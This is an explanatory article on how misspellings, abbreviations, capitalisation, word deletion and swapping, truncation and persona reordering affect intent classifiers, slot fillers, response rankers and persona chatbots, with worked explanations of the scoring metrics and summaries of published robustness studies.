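# How misspellings, word order and truncation degrade dialogue systems: intent, retrieval and persona models

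## Dialogue models and how their answers are scored

A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary typed or spoken language. Some help the user finish a task, such as booking a flight or finding a restaurant. Others chat, answer questions or play a character. Most current systems use a dialogue model, a neural network trained on recorded or staged conversations, which tend to be tidier than real ones. In *RADDLE*, a benchmark for task-oriented systems, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) attribute the difference to how researchers collect the data. Crowdworkers play users by following a template, and most of what they write is straightforward and sticks to the goal. Real users misspell, abbreviate and leave words out. A model is robust to the extent that its score does not drop when the input gets messier but the right answer stays the same. What counts as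 a right answer depends on the kind of model.

### A booking request, step by step

Peng and colleagues describe the traditional task-oriented system as four modules that run one after another to handle a message such as "book a flite from San Jose to NYC".

The first module handles language understanding through intent classification and slot filling. Intent classification picks the user's goal from a fixed list, here "book a flight" rather than "cancel a flight" or "book a hotel". Slot filling marks the words that carry the details, here "San Jose" as the origin and "NYC" as the destination. The misspelled word belongs to neither slot, but it matters for intent classification because "book" alone could also refer to a hotel or a table.

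The dialogue state tracker then keeps a running record of everything the user has asked for, stored as slot–value pairs. After this message, the record holds an origin and a destination but no date. If the user then types only "Friday", the tracker has to fill in the date and keep both cities, so it needs the dialogue context (the earlier turns of the conversation) as well as the newest message. The system can use this record to query a database of flights. A policy module uses the record and the database result to choose an action, here asking for the missing date. The last module turns the action into a sentence, such as "What day would you like to fly?"

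An error in one module can affect every module after it. If the first module wrongly returns "cancel a flight", the system can serve the wrong request even when the other three work perfectly. By 2020 researchers had also begun to replace the whole pipeline with one end-to-end model that generates the reply directly from the dialogue context.

### Choosing a reply, or writing one

A response ranker takes in the dialogue context and a list of ready-made replies, scores each reply, and returns the one with the highest score. For the flight request, the list might contain "What day are you leaving?", "Try restarting the router" and a few dozen other lines from unrelated conversations.

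*Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of computing that score. A bi-encoder turns the context into one vector (a list of numbers) and each candidate into another, then takes the dot product of the two. The candidate vectors don't depend on the context, so a system can compute them in advance and search through millions. A cross-encoder reads the context and one candidate together, so the network can compare them word by word. It is usually more accurate but much slower, because the network has to run again for every candidate. The poly-encoder is a compromise that keeps the stored candidate vectors but represents the context with several vectors instead of one. In a bi-encoder, a typo in the user's message changes the single context vector used to score every candidate.

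A persona chatbot takes in the dialogue context plus a persona, a short set of sentences describing the character it should speak as. The standard data come from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), for which crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas and pairs of workers then chatted in character, producing 10,907 conversations. The sample persona shown to the writers was a vegetarian who likes swimming, whose father used to work for Ford, whose favourite band is Maroon5 and who has just started a job in advertising design. Given that persona and the flight request, the chatbot would reply in character instead of booking a flight, and a good reply might be "New York! I'd love to go, but I only started my job last month." Some persona models rank existing replies and others write new ones word by word. For models that write replies, developers usually join the persona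 sentences and the conversation into one long input, according to *Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

A knowledge-grounded chatbot takes in facts instead of a character. *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (San Jose airport, code, SJC). The chatbot uses the facts to write a reply, such as "You'd be flying out of SJC." Noise can enter through the user's message, which may misspell a name, or through the stored facts, which may be wrong or out of date.

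### What a typo does to the input

Most language models use a tokenizer to cut text into subword tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and then look up a learned vector for each token. Common words often have their own token. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but the misspelling "develoment" becomes three tokens, "de", "vel" and "oment". The model therefore doesn't receive the token that stood for "development" in its training text.

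The tokens of a misspelled word can have very different vectors from those of the correct word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a 2022 test by Benamar and colleagues on two French versions of BERT, a 2018 language model. They drew 100 misspelled words from each of three collections of text and measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of the misspelled and correct forms, where 100% means that the vectors point the same way. The averages were 19% for legal texts, 27% for emails and 39% for medical texts.

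That measurement covers only single words, and the rest of the sentence can supply the information a misspelled word has lost. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also points to evidence that large language models have internal machinery for recovering the original token from its fragments. A model may therefore still answer correctly when a misspelling splits a word into fragments, and the only way to find out is to score its output.

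### Scores for labels and for the running record

Intent accuracy is the percentage of messages that a model labels with the correct intent. All errors count equally, so mistaking a booking for a cancellation lowers the score as much as mistaking it for a question about fares.

Slot filling needs a score that handles both missed details and invented ones. Precision is the share of the slots a model marked that are correct, recall is the share of the true slots that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

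$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the model marks "NYC" as the destination but misses "San Jose" as the origin. Precision is 1 out of 1, recall is 1 out of 2, and F1 is 67%. If the model also marks "Jose" alone as the origin, the usual exact-match rule counts that slot as wrong, so precision falls to 1 out of 2 and F1 to 50%, even though the second answer contains more of what the user wrote. F1 also counts every missing slot equally, although a booking can be made without a seat preference but not without a destination.

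The usual measure for dialogue state tracking is joint goal accuracy, the proportion of turns at which every value in the record is right. Suppose a user gives two cities in the first turn, a date in the second and a cabin class in the third, and the tracker gets the date wrong and never corrects it. The record is right after the first turn and wrong after the other two, so joint goal accuracy is 33%, even though 7 of the 9 values counted across the three turns are correct. One early error can therefore lower the score sharply, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether one value was wrong or all of them.

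Peng and colleagues score end-to-end booking systems on Inform (how often the system offers a suitable entity, such as a hotel that fits the request), Success (how often it also supplies all the information the user asked for) and BLEU, a measure of wording explained below. The Combined score summarises these by adding BLEU to the average of Inform and Success, so an Inform of 80, a Success of 60 and a BLEU of 15 give 85. It is not a percentage, and a system can raise it by phrasing its replies more like the reference, without completing any more tasks.

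### Scores for a ranked list

Recall@k is the share of conversations in which the true next reply appears among the model's top k candidates. Recall@1, which some papers call hits@1, is the share in which the true reply ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of a score that is 1 for a conversation where the true reply ranks first, 1/2 where it ranks second, 1/3 where it ranks third and so on. If the true reply ranks first, second and fifth in three conversations, Recall@1 is 33% and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.57.

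Recall@1 and mean reciprocal rank are hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates. Random guessing gives a Recall@1 of 10% and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.29 with 10 candidates, but 1% and about 0.05 with 100. Among the common test sets, Humeau and colleagues used 10 candidates for Ubuntu V2 (technical-support chats), 20 for ConvAI2 (built on the persona conversations of Zhang and colleagues) and 100 for DSTC7 (also Ubuntu support chats). A deployed ranker would have to search a far larger pool, over 100,000 replies for ConvAI2.

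The bigger weakness is that only one candidate counts as right, although some of the others, which come from elsewhere in the data, may also be reasonable replies. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, tested how much this matters by giving people the same task with five candidates, where chance is 20%. Paid crowdworkers picked the true reply 74.1% of the time for Twitter conversations and 65.9% for film dialogue. On Ubuntu support chats, workers with little or no knowledge of the system scored 52.9%, against 83.8% for eight volunteers from a computer science department. Expertise explains much of the Ubuntu gap, but the same volunteers reached only 69.7% on film dialogue. Film lines are often too short and generic to identify, so a Recall@1 of 100% is not a sensible target on data like that.

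### Scores for a written reply

BLEU compares a reply with a reference, usually the reply a human wrote at that point in the conversation. It counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises replies that are too short. BLEU-1 uses single words, BLEU-2 adds pairs, and BLEU-4 includes sequences of up to four words.

BLEU measures a reply's word overlap with one reference, not whether the reply is right. If the reference is "the flight leaves at nine", the reply "the flight leaves at five" shares 4 of its 5 words and 3 of its 4 adjacent word pairs. Its BLEU-2 is the square root of 0.80 × 0.75, or about 77 on the usual scale of 100, even though it gives the wrong time. The reply "departure is 9:00" gives the right time but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. ROUGE and CIDEr, two other overlap scores often reported with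 BLEU, have the same limitation.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared automatic scores with human ratings of the same replies. BLEU-4 correlated very weakly at best with the human ratings on both Twitter and Ubuntu conversations, and on Ubuntu no metric in the study correlated significantly with them. A drop in BLEU after typos are added to the input could therefore mean that the model misunderstood the user or that it gave the same answer in other words.

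Persona chatbots need a different check, because a fluent reply can contradict the character. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) classified pairs of sentences by whether one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. A remark about concentrating for chess tournaments entails "i like to play chess", while "How are you today?" is neutral towards "i drink espresso". They counted two statements as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to make both, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor" even though someone could be both. Their training set has 310,110 labelled pairs.

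Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, turned the idea into a number, the C score. They trained a checker on those pairs and ran it on a reply *u* against each persona sentence *p*, with +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction:

$$C(u) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{NLI}(u, p_j)$$

For the vegetarian swimmer in the earlier example, "I swim every morning" scores +1. "I swim every morning and then grill a steak" should score +1 for the swimming and −1 for the steak. The total is 0, the same as for "How are you?", so the total alone doesn't reveal the contradiction.

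The C score also has no natural full mark. Human replies averaged only 0.33 in the test by Lin and colleagues, since people don't bring up their own biography in every sentence. A model can raise its score by doing so, but *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) reports a trade-off between persona consistency and general fluency. The 2019 checker was right on 88.43% of test pairs, so if its errors were independent, it would label a reply correctly against all five sentences of a persona only about 54% of the time. Averaging over many replies reduces some of this error, and the score broadly followed human ratings of consistency, although it reversed the order of the two weakest models. The score is still widely used. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) relies on it with a checker that is 88.9% accurate, barely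 better than the 2019 one.

### Noisy input in the 1990s

Research on noisy input long predates these models. Ingels (1996) found errors in 23% of the 369 messages that people typed to a simulated Swedish car-information system, and calculated that correcting every spelling and spacing error would let a simple parser handle 83% of the messages instead of 67%. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, Allen, Miller and colleagues had students plan train routes by speaking or typing to a mid-1990s system whose speech recogniser had a 30% word error rate. Speaking took 68% of the time that typing did, but all 7 failures in 80 tasks came in spoken sessions.

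## How noisy test inputs are made and losses measured

To measure robustness, researchers usually add perturbations (deliberate changes such as misspellings or deleted words) to the inputs of a clean test set, then score the model on both versions against the same right answers. The loss is the difference between the two scores. This works only if the perturbations don't change the right answers. The size of the loss also depends heavily on how researchers make the noise.

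### One request, nine perturbations

Suppose a user tells a booking system "my daughter is coming too". The system asks where they are going, and the user types "book a flight from San Jose to NYC". The system should still recognise a booking request and ask for the date, but its record should now include two passengers as well as the two cities.

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, used the same flight request to illustrate noise they found in the traffic of a working dialogue service. The misspelling, abbreviation, casing, synonym and paraphrase examples in this table come from their paper.

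| Perturbation | Result | What produces it in real use | Does the right answer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | book a flite from San Jose to NYC | Slips of the finger, uncertain spelling | Usually, unless it changes a name or forms another word |
| Abbreviation | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC | People typing quickly | Usually, though "2" could also mean two seats |
| Casing | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC | Caps lock, habit | Yes |
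| Word deletion | book flight San Jose NYC | Terse users | Only if the details remain |
| Word swapping | book flight a from San Jose to NYC | Haste, word order carried over from another language | Usually, if the swaps are few and local |
| Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC | Ordinary variation between people | Yes, if the synonym fits |
| Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC | Ordinary variation between people | Yes, if the meaning is intact |
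| Truncation | The request without the message about the daughter | Software that keeps only recent turns | Depends on what the early turns held |
| Persona reordering | The same request, with the chatbot's persona sentences in another order | Software that assembles the model's input | Yes |

### Misspellings

Sengupta and colleagues misspelled 15% of the words in the test set, using public lists of real misspellings. They didn't ask people to misspell words on purpose, because that is not a natural task. The lists, however, carry over poorly to new languages and subjects.

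Another method imitates typing slips. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) based each edit on a particular slip: hitting the neighbouring key ("paoer" for "paper"), typing two letters in the wrong order ("sehets" for "sheets"), holding a key too long ("papper"), hitting two keys with one thumb ("pasd" for "pad") or missing the space bar ("aweek"). As a control, they replaced letters at random, which doesn't match any human error. Random letters lowered accuracy by 3.61 points and neighbouring keys by 3.07, so random character changes slightly exaggerate the damage. These figures come from five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on single questions rather than conversations.

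A reader can work out "flite" from the rest of the sentence, but some misspellings can't be corrected from context. A user who types the airport code SJO instead of SJC, for example, has asked for San José in Costa Rica instead of San Jose in California. Native speakers tried garbled questions on an earlier version of the Arabic-centred model described in *Jais 3* (2026). The model recovered the intended question almost every time, except when the error had produced another real word. The developers list similar names, acronyms, stock tickers and version numbers among the risky material.

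*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests models that operate software tools. In one example, typos in a hospital booking turned the names into "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", and the benchmark's judge marked the details as ambiguous. In another, typos in a request to generate four identifiers for new virtual machines did not change the task.

### Deletion, swapping and truncation

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) deleted only stopwords, very common words such as "the" that carry little information. For example, "Ben ate the carrot" becomes "Ben ate carrot". In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) instead removed 30% of all words at random, as did Poddar, Wang and Reinspach (2022) in *DialAug*.

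Random deletion does much more damage to a booking request. If each word has a 30% chance of being deleted, the chance that "San", "Jose" and "NYC" all remain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. About two out of three copies are therefore missing at least part of a city name. A slot-filling model can't mark missing words, so this part of the loss comes from the test input rather than the model.

Poddar and colleagues, who work on response ranking, argue that a long dialogue context is redundant enough to lose some words without changing which reply should come next. This is plausible for ranking, because even without "NYC", "What day are you leaving?" is probably still the best candidate if the other replies come from unrelated conversations. Deleting "NYC" can therefore be a fair test of a ranker, though it can be unfair to a slot filler, which has to extract the city.

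Niu and Bansal swapped neighbouring words, with at most one swap for every four words. As sources of such errors, they cite transposed words in manuscripts and blog posts, and speakers whose first language puts the verb last. Sankar and colleagues shuffled all the words in every utterance, which no ordinary user does. A full shuffle also destroys information. "From San Jose to NYC" and "from NYC to San Jose" contain the same words, so nobody can tell from a shuffled version which way the user wants to fly.

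Software usually does the truncating, for example when a conversation has grown too long for the model's input. Sankar and colleagues kept a fixed number of the most recent utterances. Poddar and colleagues cut a random number of early turns, arguing that a reply depends more on later turns, especially in task-oriented dialogue. In the flight example, cutting the first message leaves the question about the date correct but removes the second passenger, so even the best dialogue state tracker would get the record wrong.

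### Rewording and reordering

Users of deployed systems constantly use synonyms and paraphrases, which are not errors but are hard to produce automatically. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) illustrate synonym replacement with "I wishing to go to Cambridge", where the replacement introduces a grammatical error. People rated Niu and Bansal's machine-made paraphrases 3.26 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.54 for the paraphrase collection used to train the generator. The machine-made versions kept roughly the same meaning but sometimes dropped information. Sengupta and colleagues had trained staff write the synonyms and paraphrases for their test set by hand.

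Persona reordering is the cleanest perturbation in the table. Chen and colleagues tried every possible order of the persona sentences, or 120 orders for a five-sentence persona. The character is the same whether the persona first mentions being vegetarian or liking swimming. Reordering removes nothing, so missing information can't explain a worse reply.

### Checking that the right answer survived

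Some researchers check whether the labels are correct in a sample of their noisy inputs. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues had annotators look at 1,000 utterances for each kind of noise. The labels were right for 97.0% of those with word-level changes and 99.2% of those with added hesitations and self-corrections. The 3% of wrong labels could account for a noticeable part of the loss measured under word-level changes, since BERT lost only 2.4 points on the same collection of dialogues.

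Hu and colleagues used a language model to check whether perturbed questions still asked the same thing. For one perturbation, which imitates a dictation tool that compresses what the user said, only 73% of the questions passed. Excluding those that failed reduced the relative drop in accuracy from 24.1% to 14.9%.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that current tool-using models can often repair noisy wording, and that contradictory instructions hurt performance more than any other user-side noise. A contradictory instruction may have no single right answer, so a low score on these instructions means something different from a low score on typos.

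### How much noise, and where it falls

In tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained a typing error, then fell. Once every word had one, accuracy on school arithmetic problems was 30 to 40 points lower. Because the loss does not grow in proportion to the noise, researchers who misspell 10% of words and those who misspell 50% could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

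The percentage of words changed also doesn't fully describe how noisy an input is. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice the damage of making one edit in each of 50%, because a word with three errors often can't be recovered. The type of edit mattered even more. With 15.7% of characters changed in both cases, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the loss of the question's original subword tokens, since adding new tokens beside the old ones did much less damage.

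Researchers also have to decide whether to add noise to slot values, such as city names. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues kept slot values unchanged when they inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced other words, and Hu and colleagues kept numbers unchanged in their typing tests. This keeps the correct answer valid, but it also excludes the typos most likely to make a system get the city wrong.

A single test set can include some noise that alters slot values and some that doesn't. The staff who wrote synonyms and paraphrases for Sengupta and colleagues had instructions to change only the wording around the slot values. The automatic misspellings evidently had no such limit, because the number of distinct slot values in the flight data rose from 288 to 350 after misspelling. A larger slot-filling loss from misspellings than from synonyms may therefore be partly due to the changed slot values.

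### Human-written and automatic noise

Noise in test inputs is natural if people produced it and synthetic if rules or another model did. The two overlap, since a program can insert misspellings that people once made. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticise the reliance on rule-made noise in *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*. They built a slot-filling test from messages that crowdworkers had written for the RADDLE benchmark. The test covers typos, speech-recognition errors, paraphrases, wordy requests and overly short ones. They acknowledge that crowdworkers who write noisy messages to order are still not real users.

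Real noise can lower scores much more than synthetic noise does. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues asked people to speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. BERT's F1 was 93.40 on the clean test set and averaged 86.95 over four kinds of automatically generated noise, but it was 65.22 on the real recordings. The researchers attribute the difference to the mixture of problems in real speech, and a quarter of BERT's errors involved more than one.

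This comparison probably overstates the effect of noise. The recorded requests were new sentences, not noisy copies of the clean ones, so they also tested BERT on unfamiliar phrasing. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues attributed 29% of the errors to causes unrelated to robustness. Still, a small loss on automatic noise is weak evidence that a system will work well with real users.

### Average and worst-case losses

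Most tests alter randomly chosen words and report the average loss. Worst-case tests look for the change that does the most harm. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on film-review sentences that BERT had to label as positive or negative. The study used the model's gradients, which measure how strongly its error depends on each word, to find the most and least influential words. One typo per sentence lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1% when it was in a random word, to 69.0% when it was in the most influential word and to 91.7% when it was in the least influential.

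Worst-case figures are useful if someone might attack the system deliberately, or if a single bad reply would have serious consequences, but they are a poor estimate of what ordinary users will experience. Chen and colleagues chose the best and worst persona order separately for every conversation, and report that BART, a text-generating model, had a BLEU-1 score of 28.17 with the best orders and 4.73 with the worst, a drop of 83.2%. When they shuffled the personas at random 100 times, the average score was 15.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs.

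Individual replies can vary even when the average is stable, because gains in some conversations can cancel losses in others. But order alone doesn't explain the 83.2%. The model chose its words partly at random, so the best and worst of 120 attempts would probably differ considerably even if order had no influence.

### Points and per cent

If $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{noisy}}$ are the scores on the clean and noisy test sets, the two usual measures are:

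$$\text{absolute loss} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{noisy}} \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{noisy}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose an intent classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean messages correctly, but only 912 of the same messages after misspellings are added. Its accuracy falls from 95.0% to 91.2%, an absolute loss of 3.8 points and a relative loss of 4% (3.8 / 95.0). The same result can also be accurately reported as a 76% increase in errors, from 50 to 88.

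When scores are low, the relative loss looks much larger than the absolute loss. GPT-2, the other model in the persona test by Chen and colleagues, scored 16.79 with the best orders and 11.85 with the worst, a gap of 4.94 points, or 29.4%.

A ratio between two losses can also mislead, because it doesn't show how large they are. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that the model with the highest clean accuracy on one test set lost nearly nine times as much to typos as a newer model from the same family. This is good evidence that a high clean score doesn't guarantee robustness, but the losses could be about 9 points and 1 point, or 0.9 and 0.1.

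Some studies of training methods report the share of the loss that a method removes, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call the relative denoising rate. If training reduces the classifier's loss from 3.8 points to 1.9, the rate is 50%, although the score rises by only 1.9 points.

All of these figures are net results. A loss of 38 correct answers could mean that the noise made 38 correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made 60 wrong and corrected 22. Some answers also change without any noise. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of outcomes flipped between right and wrong because of small numerical differences between runs. A count of changed answers should therefore be compared with that background rate.

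### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Robustness is usually measured as the drop in score between a clean test set and a noisy one. A classifier that returns "book a flight" for every message is useless, but it counts as perfectly robust by this measure because its score is the same on both sets.

Niu and Bansal test separately for two faults that can't be told apart from a single loss figure. A model is over-sensitive if its output changes when it should not, as when it understands "book a flight" but not "reserve a flight". It is over-stable if its output stays the same when it should change, as when it books the flight after the user types "don't book a flight". The test for over-sensitivity uses "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as swapped words and paraphrases, where a small loss is a good result. The test for over-stability uses "Should-Change" edits, such as adding "not" or replacing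 "install" with "uninstall", where a small loss is a bad result.

Niu and Bansal's clearest evidence of over-stability comes from a game in which two chatbots must find the one entry that their private databases share. The bots succeeded in 94% of games with normal messages, and in 95% when every word except the names of database entries was replaced with a random one. They were ignoring everything in each other's messages except those names. A test that only misspelled or deleted the other words would have made them look extremely robust.

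The evidence from technical-support chats is less clear. Negating the user's messages did not significantly change how well two models' replies matched the reference, which Niu and Bansal take as a sign that the models ignored the negation. But the scores for matching the reference were only about 6 out of 100 before the negation, so they could not have fallen much. The wording of the replies did change, about as much as after harmless word swaps.

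Sankar and colleagues turned the idea into a diagnostic method, reasoning that a model makes little use of information if destroying it barely affects the model. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the human reply better. On persona conversations, shuffling the words in every earlier utterance raised the perplexity of a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) by only 0.01, from 40.78. The perplexity of an older type of network, which had a similar score on unshuffled conversations, rose by 2.03. The transformer's smaller increase suggests that it was treating the conversation as an unordered collection of words.

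*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) similarly found that models trained on shuffled dialogues scored on average within 2 points of models trained on correctly ordered ones, on tests of what they had learned about conversation. All these models are far smaller than current ones, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but a small loss in score is just as ambiguous for a new model.

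The remedy is to include changes that alter the right answer. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues replaced "Cambridge" with "Liverpool" in a request and updated the label to match. A model should then output "Liverpool", but it will fail if it has merely learned to predict "Cambridge" regardless of the request.

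## Intent and slot labels for a single utterance

Misspellings in a single message usually do little harm to intent classification and considerably more to slot labeling. The most detailed evidence comes from Sengupta and colleagues, who tested BERT on seven kinds of noise from real traffic.

### Seven kinds of noise, one model

The test messages came from two older collections. ATIS supplied 893 flight enquiries with 20 intents, and SNIPS supplied 700 voice-assistant requests with seven intents. A single BERT model predicted both the intent and the slot labels. BERT computes a vector for each subword token and another for a marker placed at the start of the message. One small added network predicts the intent from the marker's vector, and another predicts the slot labels from the tokens' vectors. For "Play a song by Bob Dylan", the right intent is "PlayMusic", and both "Bob" and "Dylan"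 should get the label "artist".

A program misspelled 15% of the words and, in a separate test set, put every message in capitals. Trained staff wrote the other changes by hand: abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases, different forms of the same word ("start booking a flight" for "book a flight") and, for ATIS only, punctuation. The handwritten test sets have only 98 to 243 messages each, partly because the staff skipped any message they couldn't change naturally.

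These are the scores of the model trained only on clean text, averaged over three training runs. Retraining on noisy text recovered much of the loss.

| Test input | Intent accuracy, ATIS | Intent accuracy, SNIPS | Slot F1, ATIS | Slot F1, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (average) | 97.9 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 98.7 | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 97.6 | 78.0 | 88.1 |
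| All capitals | 72.2 | 23.3 | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| Word forms | 97.4 | 98.0 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 98.5 | 89.8 | 94.9 |
| Added punctuation | 98.9 | – | 87.8 | – |

The clean row is an average over the clean versions of all the test sets. Some of the handwritten sets contain harder messages than others, so the exact loss for one kind of noise can differ a little from the gap between its row and the clean row.

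### Misspellings and intent

Misspellings lowered intent accuracy from 98.8% to 97.3% on ATIS and from 99.0% to 98.7% on SNIPS, compared with clean versions of the same messages. That is about 13 extra errors in 893 messages on ATIS and 2 in 700 on SNIPS. The noisy ATIS score is listed as 97.4% in another table in the paper.

In their discussion, Sengupta and colleagues write that misspellings change intent accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, but their results show a loss of 1.5 points on ATIS. Some later papers cite the study as evidence that misspellings substantially degrade both intent classification and slot filling. The results support this only for slot filling. The mistake probably comes from the abstract, which reports substantial losses for all seven kinds of noise together.

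When a word is misspelled, the model can still identify the intent because most messages contain several clues to it. In "book a flite from San Jose to NYC", "from", "to" and the two city names all suggest a flight, even though "flight" is misspelled.

The test sets also make the intent easy to guess. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, the 2026 comparison of 41 models, reports that 70.8% of the ATIS test messages have the same intent, a request for flights. A model that guesses "flight" when unsure will usually be right. SNIPS has only seven intents, and 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on it without training for the task. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 25.0% on a collection with 60 intents.

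Misspellings can do more harm where the intents are harder to tell apart. *A Financial Service Chatbot based on Deep Bidirectional Transformers* (2020) reports that BERT's intent accuracy fell from 94% to 83.5% when each question contained one misspelled word from outside the system's vocabulary. This loss is larger than the one on ATIS, even though an average ATIS message of 11.3 words had about 1.7 misspellings. The difference may be because a financial question often depends on a single term, such as the name of a fund or the number of a tax form. The misspellings were also synthetic, whereas Sengupta and colleagues used real ones, some of which may have been in BERT's training text.

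### Why the slots suffer more

The same misspellings lowered slot F1 from 95.6 to 86.5 on ATIS and from 96.3 to 91.2 on SNIPS. Slot filling has less redundancy to draw on because the model has to label each word separately. When a user misspells a city, the unfamiliar subword tokens appear where the model needs to recognise the city. The surrounding words may still help, since "from" suggests that an origin comes next, but the rest of the message can't replace the name.

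Sengupta and colleagues found that misspellings affected some slots more than others. The model often mislabelled times of day when "night" was spelled "nite", but it made fewer errors on misspelled weekdays such as "suntday", perhaps because "suntday" still ends in "day".

Exact-match scoring adds to the loss because longer values are more likely to contain a misspelling. If the misspellings were spread evenly across a message, 15% of one-word values and 28% of two-word values (1 − 0.85²) would contain at least one. Most of the misspellings in this test fell outside the slot values, so the real shares were lower. The loss of 9.1 points on ATIS therefore suggests that the model failed on a large share of the values that did contain an error, although misspelled neighbouring words may also have contributed.

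Added punctuation can cause slot errors even when every word is spelled correctly. The ATIS training messages have no punctuation. When staff added some to the test messages, intent accuracy didn't drop, but slot F1 fell by 8.6 points. In a message ending "to Pittsburgh.", the model labelled the full stop as part of the city name. In "from Columbus, Ohio to", it missed both the city and the state. Software can easily strip a full stop before searching for flights, but a missing origin would carry over into later turns.

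Abbreviations lower slot scores by 16.5 points on ATIS and 8.9 on SNIPS. They also lower intent accuracy by 12.3 points on ATIS, but by only 0.7 on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues note that many of the ATIS abbreviations are specific to travel, such as "tix" for "tickets", while those in SNIPS are general, such as "@" for "at". They suspect that the general ones were more common in BERT's original training text.

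### One kind of noise dominates the average

Sengupta and colleagues report an average loss of 13.5% in intent accuracy and 18.9 points in slot F1. These averages depend heavily on the messages in capitals.

On SNIPS, the six noisy intent scores average 85.8%, which is 12.5 points below the clean score of 98.3%. Excluding the score for capitals, the other five average 98.3%, so capitals account for the average loss. On ATIS, excluding capitals reduces the average intent loss from 11.3 points to 8.9. The average slot loss falls from 15.9 points to 6.5 on ATIS and from 18.3 to 3.6 on SNIPS.

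Capitals do so much damage because this version of BERT is case-sensitive and its vocabulary lacks most fully capitalised words. Its tokenizer cuts "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", for example, although "would" is a single token. Capitals break up nearly every word this way, whereas misspellings break up about one in seven and leave the others intact to compensate.

The intent scores suggest that the model could extract very little from such messages. Its accuracy on ATIS was 72.2%, only slightly above the 70.8% that a program would score by answering "flight" every time. On SNIPS, where no single answer would score well, accuracy was 23.3%, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven intents.

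This failure is also the easiest to prevent. A developer can convert all text to lower case during both training and use. Misspellings are harder to correct because the software must first identify which word the user meant.

### When synonyms do more harm than typos

Synonyms and paraphrases reduce intent accuracy more than slot F1, which reverses the usual pattern. On ATIS, synonyms lowered intent accuracy by 19.8 points and slot F1 by only 2.8, while paraphrases lowered them by 18.6 and 3.0 points. These messages contained only ordinary, correctly spelled English words, so unfamiliar tokens can't be the main cause.

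Sengupta and colleagues traced the errors to single words that the model had learned to associate with an intent. In the ATIS training messages, "flight" usually appears in requests for flights, and "plane" in questions about the type of aircraft. When a test message used "plane" to mean a flight, the model changed its prediction from the flight intent to the aircraft intent, even though the rest of the message was still about getting from one city to another.

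The effect of rewording depends on the training messages. On SNIPS, paraphrases lowered intent accuracy by only 0.2 points, and synonyms had a negligible effect. Outside the slot values, SNIPS contains 842 different words and ATIS only 430, although ATIS messages are longer. A model that has seen a request worded in many ways is less likely to rely on any one word. SNIPS also has fewer intents, and they differ more from each other, so replacing a word is less likely to lead the model to the wrong intent.

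Slot labeling held up because the staff didn't change the slot values. Replacing "flight" with a synonym leaves "San Jose" intact, and "from" and "to" usually stay in place. Performance therefore drops most when noise changes the words a decision depends on, which are the slot values for slot labeling and a handful of nouns for intent classification on ATIS.

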